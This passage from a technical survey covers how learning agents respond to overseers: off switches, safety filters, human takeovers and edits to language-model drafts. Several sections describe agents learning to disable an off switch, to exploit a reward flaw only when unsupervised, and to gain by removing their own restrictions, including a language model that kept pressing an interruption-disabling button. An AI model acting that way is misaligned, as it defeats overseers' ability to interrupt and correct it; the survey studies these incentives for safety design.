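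Whether a learner has these incentives depends on its algorithm. Langlois and Everitt compare four. Three of them estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of each executed action by adding its reward to the estimated value of the next state, but they estimate that next value differently:

- *Q-learning* uses the value of the best action in the next state, whether or not the overseer would allow it.
- *Virtual Sarsa* draws an action from the agent's own policy and uses its value.
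- *Empirical Sarsa* uses the value of the action that is actually executed, after any change by the overseer.

The fourth, an evolution strategy called UH-CMA-ES, estimates no action values. It tries out whole policies and shifts toward those that collect more reward.

The equations that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa solve do not include $P_A$. Langlois and Everitt prove that both algorithms converge to the policy that would be best without an overseer, so neither algorithm has either incentive. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future interventions but ignores the overseer's effect on the current action, so it has only the state incentive, while the evolution strategy has both.

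### A supervisor that simulates the agent

Langlois and Everitt built a small environment to distinguish the four algorithms. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. It can then complete the task, exploit a flaw in the reward function, or abort.

| | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 | −3 |
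| Reality | 2 | 3 | −3 |

Before the agent acts in the real world, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor makes the real agent abort.

Because the agent explores at random, the action occasionally goes through, and Q-learning correctly learns that exploiting the flaw in reality earns 3 when it does. It therefore values choosing reality at $0.9\times3+0.1\times1=2.8$ and choosing simulation at $0.9\times1+0.1\times3=1.2$. It chooses reality, and the supervisor almost always makes it abort.

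Empirical Sarsa values the next state by what the supervisor lets happen there. Choosing reality is worth $0.9\times(-3)+0.1\times1=-2.6$, and choosing simulation is worth $0.9\times1+0.1\times(-3)=0.6$, so it chooses simulation. The evolution strategy does better still by completing the task in simulation and exploiting the flaw only in reality.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
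|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

The averages follow from the rewards and exclude random exploration after training. All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with the same policy. An honest agent that chose reality and always completed the task would earn 1.8.

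Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the most desirable algorithms here, even though they earn the least, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. But these algorithms ignore the supervisor only because of how they estimate future value. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which analyses the same model, notes that ignoring how overrides work is generally suboptimal for the agent. A designer who switches to an algorithm better at maximising reward could therefore introduce both incentives by accident.

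### Off switches and whisky

The idea of a learner that ignores interventions comes from work on off switches. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong described a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Trying to fetch a box is therefore worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although the designer wanted it to fetch boxes. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if it eventually learns to act as though no further interruption will come. They proved that Q-learning has this property and that ordinary Sarsa does not, but that a small change to Sarsa's update gives it the property. Virtual Sarsa makes the same change.

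*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this problem. An agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. The direct path crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of interrupting the agent, which freezes it for the rest of the 100-step episode. A button off that path disables the interruption. With a direct route of 8 steps and a detour to the button of 12, the direct route earns 42 or −100, an average of −29, while the detour always earns 38. An agent that maximises reward will press the button, but the designer wants it to leave the button alone.

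In another of their tests, the agent can drink a flask of whisky on its way to the goal. The whisky is worth 5 points but makes 90% of the agent's later actions random. Here the agent should account for the change to its actions and walk around the flask.

When Langlois and Everitt ran their four algorithms on slightly modified versions of both tests, none got both right:

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
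|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Q-learning values the position after the whisky as if the agent could still walk straight to the goal, so drinking the whisky appears to add 5 points with no downside. Leike and colleagues had attributed such differences in behavior to whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning.

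A designer can get both the off switch and the whisky right by deciding which action the agent records. For the off switch, the designer could record the executed action, so that Q-learning ignores the intervention. For the whisky, the designer could record the action the agent chose, so that the random stumbling becomes part of how the environment responds and the agent learns to avoid the whisky. This choice could determine whether an agent learns to disable its overseer, although it made almost no difference to the scores of off-policy algorithms in the quadrotor benchmark.

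These results apply only partly to the overseers in earlier sections. The proofs for Q-learning require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. An overseer that blocks a fatal action every time prevents this, so the agent's estimate for that action may never become accurate. Orseau and Armstrong avoid this by letting interruptions fail with a probability that shrinks over time, which would be unacceptable at the top of a staircase. The results also do not show how policy-gradient methods such as PPO behave. Langlois and Everitt tested a simple one, REINFORCE, on a separate problem, and it behaved differently from all four algorithms above.

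### The same tests with language models

Researchers now run these tests on language models too, and a warning can change how the models behave. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 plan routes through the gridworlds and revise a written set of rules after every three attempts. When the model received only its rewards, it learned to avoid the whisky but kept pressing the button, just as Empirical Sarsa did. When it also received a one-bit warning after each dangerous step, it avoided both.

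The warning did not block any actions, but it gave the model a reason to leave the button alone, which the reward did not do. It still worked when half of the harmless steps also triggered warnings. However, the warning system already had to treat pressing the button as dangerous, and Gallego ran only three short trials per setting.

A model can also pass the off-switch test for the wrong reason. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) showed models the grid without explaining its symbols. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an open-weight model, got close to the maximum safety score, but its reasoning showed that it had walked onto the interruption tile because it mistook the tile for an item to collect.

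### What changes when the overseer shows a permitted set

An agent that chooses from a permitted set executes the action it chooses. If the set depends only on the state, the agent cannot widen its current options by changing its policy, so it has no policy incentive to try. That incentive can return if the overseer uses the agent's behaviour to decide what to permit, as with the shields that Heck and colleagues built from logs.

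The state incentive can remain, because some states have better permitted actions than others. In a small example from *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020), an agent chooses between two roads. The upper road leads to a fork where an unsafe branch gives a reward of 3 and a safe one gives 1. The lower road is safe and gives a reward of 2.

Suppose an upper road leads to a fork with an unsafe branch worth 3 and a safe branch worth 1, while a lower road is worth 2. If forbidden actions are removed only when the agent acts, and not when it learns, it takes the upper road expecting 3, finds the unsafe branch closed, and gets 1. Kalweit and colleagues also use the permitted set in the learning update, as does the discrete masking in the quadrotor benchmark. The agent then learns that the upper road is worth only 1, so it takes the lower road and gets 2.

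The same foresight would give an agent a reason to switch off the overseer. Suppose a button at the start opens the unsafe branch, and pressing it subtracts 0.5 from the agent's return. The agent with the improved update expects 2 without pressing the button and 2.5 if it does, so it presses. The other agent already expects 3 without pressing, so it leaves the button alone and ends up with 1. As in the off-switch test, the agent that plans well around its restrictions is also the one that expects to gain from removing them.

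The overseer could prevent this by leaving the button press out of the permitted set, and a correcting overseer could override the press. Both require the designer to know which actions weaken the overseer. That may be feasible for a shield with an explicit model, but nobody knew in advance that the top corner of the Road Runner screen would defeat the Blocker.

Corrections also let the agent steer the overseer through its proposals. If every correction is a permitted action, the agent could have proposed it directly, so provoking the overseer gives it no new actions. But provoking corrections can still spare the agent from learning something difficult, such as when to brake. The robots that collided in 98.3% of episodes without their filter had relied on the filter for that skill.

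### Overrides in a competitive game

An opponent may also benefit when a filter overrides a robot. If the opponent steps into the robot's path, the planned move may become unsafe, and the filter will replace it with a more cautious one. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, studied filtered robots in a touchdown game. They did not test whether opponents learned to provoke overrides, but their results show how much frequent overrides can weaken a player trained without them.

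In the simulated game, two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The filter assumes the worst possible move by the opponent and looks for the safe action closest to the one the robot proposed. If it finds none, it switches to a separate policy it has learned for staying safe.

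Wu and colleagues trained one set of robots with this filter on and compared them with robots trained by four other safe-learning methods, which used penalties, limits on violations or early termination of unsafe episodes. They tested each of those four methods both without the filter and with it added after training. They measured each robot's exploitability as its strongest tournament opponent's share of wins minus that opponent's share of losses.

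The robots that had trained with the filter won 76.5% of their games, and their exploitability was 0.11. If there were no draws, their strongest opponent won about 55 or 56 games out of 100. Exploitability for the other eight ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, so on the same assumption their strongest opponents won at least 77 games out of 100.

Adding the filter after training made robots that had trained without it safer but hardly improved their play. For one method, the share of games without a violation rose from 69.1% to 91.5%, but no method's win rate changed by more than 7.4 percentage points. These robots repeatedly proposed unsafe actions in some states, so the filter intervened often and disrupted their play. In a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, the filter cut the win rate of the early-termination robots from 68.1% to 46.0%. Robots that trained with the filter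 had learned tactics that it overrode less often.

Wu and colleagues also extend Oh and colleagues' theorem to two-player games. If both players have perfect filters and neither can gain by changing its policy in the filtered game, then neither can gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game. As with a single agent, any safe policy that would have done better was already available during training.

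The theorem does not cover reckless opponents or imperfect filters. The learned filter was imperfect, and the robots that trained with it still broke a safety rule in 10% of games. The tournament included reckless opponents, because half of the comparison robots had no filter. But none of the opponents had trained to beat the filtered robots, and one that had might find weaknesses that the 0.11 figure does not reflect.

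Wu and colleagues also tested a real robot against a person, with the robot attacking in ten rounds and defending in ten. The robot trained with the filter scored in seven of its attacks and held out until the end of the round in seven of its defences. The best of the four comparison methods, tested without a filter, succeeded in five attacks and six defences. With so few rounds, that difference could easily be chance, although the person also moved faster on average against the filter-trained robot in both roles.

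## Robots that learn when a person takes the controls

In *intervention learning*, a person watches a robot work, takes over when it goes wrong, and hands back control once the trouble is over. The robot then trains on what the person did. The person who blocked actions in the Atari games only had to recognise a catastrophe, but here the person also has to show the robot how to recover. The robot's actions between takeovers are informative too, because the person saw them and let the robot continue.

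### Why a robot needs corrections for its own mistakes

The simplest way for a robot to learn from a person is imitation. The person performs the task, and the robot trains to choose the same actions in the same states. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why this can fail on long tasks. A robot that drifts slightly off course reaches states that the person never visited. Like the robots that trained behind a safety filter, it lacks data there, so one mistake tends to lead to more.

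Suppose that a task lasts $T$ steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that $\epsilon$ is the probability that the robot's action differs from the person's in the states the person visits. If $\pi$ is the robot's policy and $\pi^*$ the person's, the total cost $J$ satisfies

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon.$$

The square arises because the robot can make a mistake at any of $T$ steps, and one mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. On some tasks, the total error does grow this fast.

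Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The robot first imitates the person as before. It then performs the task itself, and the person labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken. The robot adds these labels to all its earlier data, retrains and repeats the process. If $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the states that the robot itself visits, the bound becomes

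$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person takes over straight afterwards.

For example, suppose a robot follows a lane and incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside it. The person never leaves the lane, and the robot's error rate is 0.001. The second column below gives the expected cost for a robot that never returns to the lane after a mistake. The last column assumes that the person could always return after at most three steps outside the lane, so $u=3$.

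| Steps | Robot that never recovers | Plain imitation bound | Bound with $u=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 40 | 0.6 |
| 400 | 70.5 | 160 | 1.2 |

The advantage depends on the robot being able to recover from its mistakes. If a wrong move sends it down a staircase, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the second bound is no better than the first. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that DAgger's bound also relies on finding a policy with a low error rate in the states the robot visits.

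Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps, because the person's laps were all alike and rarely showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training. In a Super Mario game, the imitating player often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert (a planning program) always jumped from further away. DAgger's player got stuck too, but the expert then labeled those positions, and the player learned to get out.

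### Takeovers instead of labels

In DAgger, the person supplies an action for every state, often without feeling its effect. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this makes the labels worse, since people steer by reacting to how the vehicle responds. In their version, the person takes over when they judge the situation unsafe and keeps full control until they hand it back. The robot adds only these recovery actions to its data.

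They call the states in which the person leaves the robot alone the *permitted set*. It contains states rather than actions. Nobody writes the set down, so they estimate it from the takeovers. They train several neural networks on the same data and call the amount of disagreement between the networks the robot's doubt. The threshold is the average doubt at the last quarter of the takeovers, and every state with less doubt counts as permitted.

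Kelly and colleagues checked this estimate on a simulated car that had to weave between parked ones. The car had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started inside the estimated set, compared with 7.5 when it started in similar positions outside it. A somewhat higher threshold would have marked dangerous areas as safe, and a lower one would have been too cautious. They also trained policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. The policy that learned from takeovers had no collisions, and those that learned by plain imitation and DAgger had one each, but there were too few collisions to rank the methods.

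### Silence as permission

A robot that learns only from recoveries may never learn to avoid the situations that require them. Suppose one road always leads to a skid and another doesn't. The person takes over only during the skid, so the data show how to recover from it but not which road to choose. A robot that always takes the bad road and then recovers has copied every correction perfectly, yet the person would still have to step in each time.

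In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) use both the person's takeovers and the time when the person does nothing. They assume that the person regards some actions in some states as good enough, lets the robot continue while it keeps to them, and takes over as soon as it doesn't. The robot's actions therefore count as acceptable until the person takes over, which shows where the set of acceptable actions ends.

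The longer account by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, turns this into three constraints on a score $Q(s,a)$. The score is a cost, so lower is better, and the robot always picks the action with the lowest score. With a fixed threshold $B$, the constraints are:

- $Q(s,a)\le B$ for actions that the person let pass;
- $Q(s,a)>B$ for the robot's last actions before a takeover;
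- $Q(s,a)<Q(s,a')$ for the person's own action $a$ and every alternative $a'$.

Training penalises the score by the amount it breaks each constraint. Suppose $B=0$ and a car drives straight toward a wall until the person takes over and steers left. If the score for "straight" was −0.4 just before the takeover, the second constraint adds a penalty of 0.4, which pushes that score up. If the scores at the takeover are 0.3 for left, −0.4 for straight and 0.1 for right, the third constraint adds a penalty of $0.7+0.2=0.9$, which makes left more attractive than the other two.

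The actions with $Q(s,a)\le B$ form a permitted set that the robot has inferred from corrections and silence. The third constraint alone could not produce this set, because it only ranks actions and does not show where the acceptable ones end. Each moment of silence works like passing an allow/deny check, but the approval can extend to other actions because the score depends on general features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.

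Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that had to learn a sharp right turn. They labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover, about 3 metres of driving, as bad. The car learned to avoid collisions consistently after 1,120 steps, 311 of them under human control. Copying only the recoveries, as in HG-DAgger, took fewer steps (560, with 223 under human control), but the car weaved. Its steering was about 60% jerkier than that of the car that also learned from the periods when the person did not take over. A car trained by plain imitation never learned to avoid collisions, even with 1,680 steps of human driving. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues' method had the lowest error for a given amount of data.

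The simulations also showed that an expert can intervene too readily, which keeps the car from making mistakes it could learn from, or too rarely, which gives it too few corrections. Inconsistent takeovers also limited learning. In a racing game where the simulated expert scored similar-looking situations very differently, learning was fast at first but then stalled. Inconsistent takeovers put similar actions on both sides of the boundary, so no score can satisfy all the constraints.

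### When people actually step in

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested such assumptions on eight people familiar with operating robots remotely. Each person supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks of moving or assembling objects. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 steps, and the person was in control for roughly 40,000 of them. The researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and judged each action by the policy's estimates of how close the robot was to success.

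People tended to take over after the robot had stalled or lost ground, but its current action was about as good when they took over as when they didn't. In data the researchers had set aside, a rule based on recent progress predicted 61% of takeovers, while a rule based on the quality of the current action predicted 45%. But when the progress rule predicted a takeover, one happened less than a fifth of the time.

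If people take over only once the robot stops making progress, they let some bad actions pass first. The lack of intervention just before a takeover is therefore weaker evidence that the robot's actions were permitted. A method that treats non-intervention as approval needs a rule for how far back before the takeover to label actions as bad.

The corrections were often poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared the number of steps needed to reach the goal after the person's action with the number needed after the best action. The ratio averaged 3.16 for takeovers, compared with 1.91 when people demonstrated the task from the start. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal. People also sometimes steered the robot toward a different solution from the one it was learning, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right.

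In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied 3,585 corrections from a larger group of 120 people, who supervised a real robot arm as it put shapes into matching holes. Here too, the decision to step in depended on the robot's recent path as well as its current position. They also cite their earlier finding that people stepped in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent, so a takeover does not always mean that the robot has crossed a boundary.

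The timing of a correction can help the robot infer what the person wants. A model identified the intended hole more accurately from the moment of the takeover and the person's first movement together than from the movement alone. Timing helped only when the researchers excluded corrections made in the last tenth of the robot's motion. It also didn't improve accuracy once the person had let go of the arm, because people usually released it very close to the hole.

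In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang (2026), again working with Fitzgerald, used 876 of these corrections to learn what people valued. One version of the method assumes that the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse before a takeover, so each moment is better than the next. Another assumes that each moment of the corrected path is better than the matching moment of the path the robot had planned. In early comparisons, the first version was better at predicting the time left until a takeover, with an average error of 0.94 seconds compared with 1.18, while the second was better at identifying the goal.

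Comparing neighbouring moments avoids dividing actions strictly into good and bad, and it doesn't require the robot's path or the person's to be optimal. But Wang tested only how well the learned values predicted takeovers and goals and did not use them to train a robot.

Whether a person takes over may also depend on what they expect the robot to do. *MILE* (2025), by Korkmaz and Bıyık, models a person who takes over when their own action seems sufficiently better than the one they expect from the robot. In a study with a real robot, people intervened about 30% to 40% of the time, and the model predicted these interventions better than a standard classifier did. Under this model, a person who overestimates the robot may not intervene when they should.

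### Copying a correction or using it as evidence

Copying a correction exactly makes sense if the person is nearly always right, which corresponds to a very large $\beta$ in the formula from Jeon and colleagues. If the person is less reliable, the robot can use the correction to decide what to try and use the task's reward to decide what to keep.

Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method, also called Q-OIL, adds a small bonus to the reward for every action the person takes and gives only a little weight to direct imitation. The bonus encourages the robot to explore near the corrections, and it matters less as takeovers become rarer.

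A careless version of this bonus would reward the robot for needing help. With a bonus of 0.025 per step and a discount of 0.99, endless correction would be worth $0.025/(1-0.99)=2.5$, while completing one of the paper's real-robot tasks earns 1. An ordinary value estimate would also credit the bonus to the mistakes that led to the takeover. Q-OIL therefore keeps two estimates. One includes only the task reward. The other adds the bonus to the person's action but uses the first estimate for everything afterwards, so the robot gains nothing by stalling before a takeover. In simulation without this separation, performance fell as the bonus grew.

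Four people then supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL did best. On a real robot arm with one supervisor, Q-OIL's success rates on three tasks were 10% to 50% higher than the other methods', and it required almost 30% less human effort. Two harder tasks required two arms. In the first, Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of trials, while a method that combined imitation and reward without the bonus never did. In the second, pouring coffee beans, Q-OIL succeeded in 70% of trials and the other method in 30%, though with only 10 trials each.

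Copying simulated supervisors' takeovers was competitive with Q-OIL when the supervisors always succeeded at the task. As the supervisors got worse, Q-OIL's lead over copying grew.

*When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, 2026) uses a person's corrections to define which adjustments a robot may try. The person nudges the robot during 8 to 10 runs of each task as it follows a trained policy, which stays unchanged throughout. The robot learns when it may adjust its movements from the moments just before the nudges, and which directions are useful from the nudges themselves. The arm has seven joints, but two or three combinations of joint movements accounted for at least 96% of the nudges' total squared size. The robot then tries its own adjustments in those directions, and the reward determines which it uses.

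The researchers compared this with a policy that copied the nudges. Each score is the number of successes in 12 trials on a real robot.

| Task | Original policy | Copying the corrections | Choosing by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Inserting a marker | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Stacking cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Copying made tray stacking worse than no correction. But the copying policy could move all seven joints freely, while the reward-trained policy was limited in direction, so some of the gap may come from those limits rather than from the reward. Singh and colleagues trained another copying policy with the same limits and found that its typical adjustments were still 3.7 times as large as those of the reward-trained policy. They did not report how often this second policy succeeded.

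These methods ask for different skills from the person:

| Method | What the robot takes from the person | What the person must do well |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | The right action in every state the robot visits | Choose well in any state, even without control |
| HG-DAgger | Recovery actions to copy | Notice danger in time and recover well |
| Spencer and colleagues | Recovery actions, and silence as approval | Also step in at a consistent boundary |
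| Q-OIL | Places worth exploring | Point roughly toward success |
| Singh and colleagues | When to adjust, and in which directions | Step in at the right moments and nudge in useful directions |

The last two methods can work with a less skilled person because a reward shows whether the robot succeeded. They also need the robot to try things and sometimes fail. Failure does little harm when the task is stacking cups, but a car that has just avoided a crash should not go back and test other ways of steering. It is safer for the car to copy a competent driver's recovery, even if a better one exists.

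## Language models trained on users' edits

When a user rewrites part of an email drafted by a language model, the edit is a correction because it replaces the model's text with the user's. Users of writing and coding assistants make these corrections to get a usable result, and developers can train models on the edits. The state is the prompt $x$, the action is the whole response $y$, and the permitted set contains every response the user would have used unchanged. That set is usually very large, and an edit shows only one member of it.

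### Judging a response or rewriting it

Developers more often train language models on people's judgments. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), paid annotators see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that score highly. The usual formula for a preference pair is

$$P(y_A\text{ beats }y_B\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

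where $r$ is the reward. Two equally good responses each win half of the time, and a response whose reward is higher by 2 wins about 88% of the time. This is the formula of Jeon and colleagues for a choice between two options.

An approve-or-reject judgment shows whether one response is in the permitted set. An A-or-B judgment reveals less about that set, because both responses could be acceptable or both bad. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, add that the two responses may differ in too many ways to tell why one was chosen. A draft and its edited version differ only where the user changed something. In their study, 18 professional writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 model-written paragraphs. Expert readers preferred the writers' versions to model-edited versions, and the model-edited versions to the unedited drafts.

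### Inferring a preference from edits

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced the setting that later work builds on. An assistant writes a response and the user edits it. The *edit cost* is the smallest number of tokens (words, word pieces or punctuation marks) that one must insert, delete or replace to turn the response into the edited version. The aim is to keep the total edit cost low over many rounds.

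The CIPHER method does not change the model's weights. After each edit, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain the edit, such as "bullet points". For a new document, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier documents, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt. The user can read and correct these descriptions.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER over 200 rounds with GPT-4 simulating the user. The user's hidden preference depended on the type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia articles and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. CIPHER cut editing of summaries by 31% and of emails by 73%, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. A method that inferred a single preference for all documents increased editing of the summaries by 20%.

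In a small test, three people edited summaries to match a stated preference. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those from an assistant that knew the preference.

### Three ways to train on one edit

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, train the model itself. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the model that wrote the draft $y$, let $y'$ be the edited version, and let $\pi$ be the model in training. An edit can serve as:

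- a text to imitate, in which case training maximises $\log\pi(y'|x)$;
- a preference pair in which $y'$ beats $y$, in which case direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model, maximises

$$\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right);$$

- a cost, in which case a second model learns to predict the edit cost $c(x,y)$ of any response, and reinforcement learning lowers the predicted cost without moving too far from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

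In the third case, the best policy $\pi_*$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

Suppose a model drafts this email for Ana: "Hi Sam, thanks for the report. Please send the figures by Friday. Best, Ana". Ana finds the middle sentence a little blunt and changes it to "Could you send the figures by Friday?" She has replaced "Please" and the full stop and inserted "you", so the edit counts as 3 tokens. She would have been just as happy with "I'd be grateful for the figures by Friday." If the model had written "Thursday" by mistake, she would have fixed it by changing one token.

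The table gives the probability of each version before training and after several possible outcomes of training.

| Middle sentence | Cost | Before | Imitation | Pair, good outcome | Pair, bad outcome | Cost known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please send … by Friday. (draft) | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Could you send … by Friday? (edit) | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| I'd be grateful for … by Friday. | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 |
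| Could you send … by Thursday? | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.18 |

A model trained by imitation scores best when it gives the edited sentence probability 1. That is harmless for this email, since Ana needs only one acceptable version. But this training treats "I'd be grateful" as no better than the wrong date, and the model may apply the same preference to emails where "Could you" fits badly.

The preference pair concerns only the ratio of the edited sentence's probability to the draft's. This ratio rises from 0.2 to 5 in both "pair" columns, so with $\beta=0.5$ they get the same score, although in one of them the model gives the wrong date 70% of the time. The pair doesn't rule out either of the other versions, and it can still unfairly penalize the draft, which Ana might have sent on a busier day.

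The last column applies the formula for $\pi_*$ with $\beta=1$ and costs in tokens. "I'd be grateful" gets a high probability because Ana would not have edited it. But the version with the wrong date is three times as likely as the blunt request, because it takes fewer tokens to fix. The column also assumes that the costs of all four versions are known, but the edit reveals only the draft's cost. The cost model would have to estimate the others from other emails.

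*DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an assistant that summarises users' changes to an email's format and style for later use, but does not learn from changes to content such as specific dates. A changed date usually applies only to the email being edited.

### What the guarantees assume

For imitation and preference pairs, Misra and colleagues assume that users edit in a particular way. If $q(y'|x,y)$ is the probability that the user turns $y$ into $y'$, then

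$$\frac{q(y'|x,y)}{q(y|x,y')}=\frac{\pi_*(y'|x)}{\pi_*(y|x)}.$$

They also assume that, whatever the draft, the user turns it into the single best response with a probability of at least $\gamma>0$.

Under these assumptions, editing brings the model's output closer to the best policy. If $d$ is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place, the error in the edited texts is at most $(1-\gamma)d$. With $d=0.5$, a thorough editor with $\gamma=0.8$ reduces the error to at most 0.1, but a casual one with $\gamma=0.2$ may reduce it only to 0.4. A model that imitates the edits will still have this remaining error, however many edits it is trained on.

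Training on preference pairs has no such floor. The number of edits needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, multiplied by a factor that is large when the pairs contain little information about what the trained model will write. The "Thursday" email is an example of this lack of information.

Someone like Ana, who accepts several answers, violates both assumptions. She would change "Please" to "Could you" but never the reverse, while under the equation she would make the reverse change about a quarter as often. She would also leave both "Could you" and "I'd be grateful" alone, so there is no single response that she might turn every draft into.

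The guarantee for learning from costs needs neither assumption, but it does require a cost function simple enough to learn and an original model that already writes good responses reasonably often. In theory, this makes learning from costs the best suited of the three methods to a user who would accept many different answers. Misra and colleagues did not test it because their version was too hard to implement.

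### Tests with simulated users

Misra and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, played the user. A "strong" user fixed everything that conflicted with its hidden preferences, while a "weak" user fixed only a random selection of those conflicts each time. Strong users did all the editing in the tests.

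They also tried two combinations. EarlyEnsemble adds the imitation and preference objectives together during training. In Ana's example, the imitation part would favour the good "pair" outcome over the bad one, because it gives the edited sentence twice the probability. LateEnsemble keeps the imitation, DPO and EarlyEnsemble models and chooses among them for each new task. In round $t$, it picks the one with the lowest

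$$\frac{C}{N}-\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}},$$

where $C$ is the model's total edit cost so far and $N$ is the number of times it has had a turn. The second term gives rarely used models another chance.

The table shows the average edit size as a fraction of the draft's length, over 200 rounds and three runs. The last column gives each method's largest shortfall from the best method in any setting.

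| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| EarlyEnsemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| LateEnsemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

Imitation learned almost nothing from weak users' summaries, as the theory predicts for a small $\gamma$. DPO was less sensitive to the kind of user and did best on emails, but on summaries from strong users it was worse than no training. Some models trained on preference pairs repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to trim their output.

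Misra and colleagues favour LateEnsemble because it had the smallest shortfall in their tests, which involved no human editors. But it was not the best method in any of the four settings, and its lead over EarlyEnsemble (0.159 to 0.161) was far smaller than the variation between runs. There is clearer evidence that combining imitation with preference pairs greatly improved the summaries.

### Learning when several answers are correct

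An edit can carry more bits than an approval, but recent theory shows that it is not always more useful. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compares learners that see all the correct answers to a question (a permitted set), a yes or no on one proposed answer (an allow/deny check), or one correct answer that somebody else chose (a correction without the draft). The paper proves that single correct answers can be much less informative than either alternative.

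One of their examples can be adapted to email. Suppose every email must end with "Best", "Thanks" or "Cheers". Most of the users a model might face accept "Best" in every email, plus one of the other two, and which one depends on the email and the user. One user accepts "Thanks" and "Cheers" everywhere but never "Best". Emails that end only in "Thanks" or "Cheers" could come from either kind of user, however many the model sees. But if the user says just once whether "Best" is acceptable, the model can always write "Best" after a yes or "Thanks" after a no.

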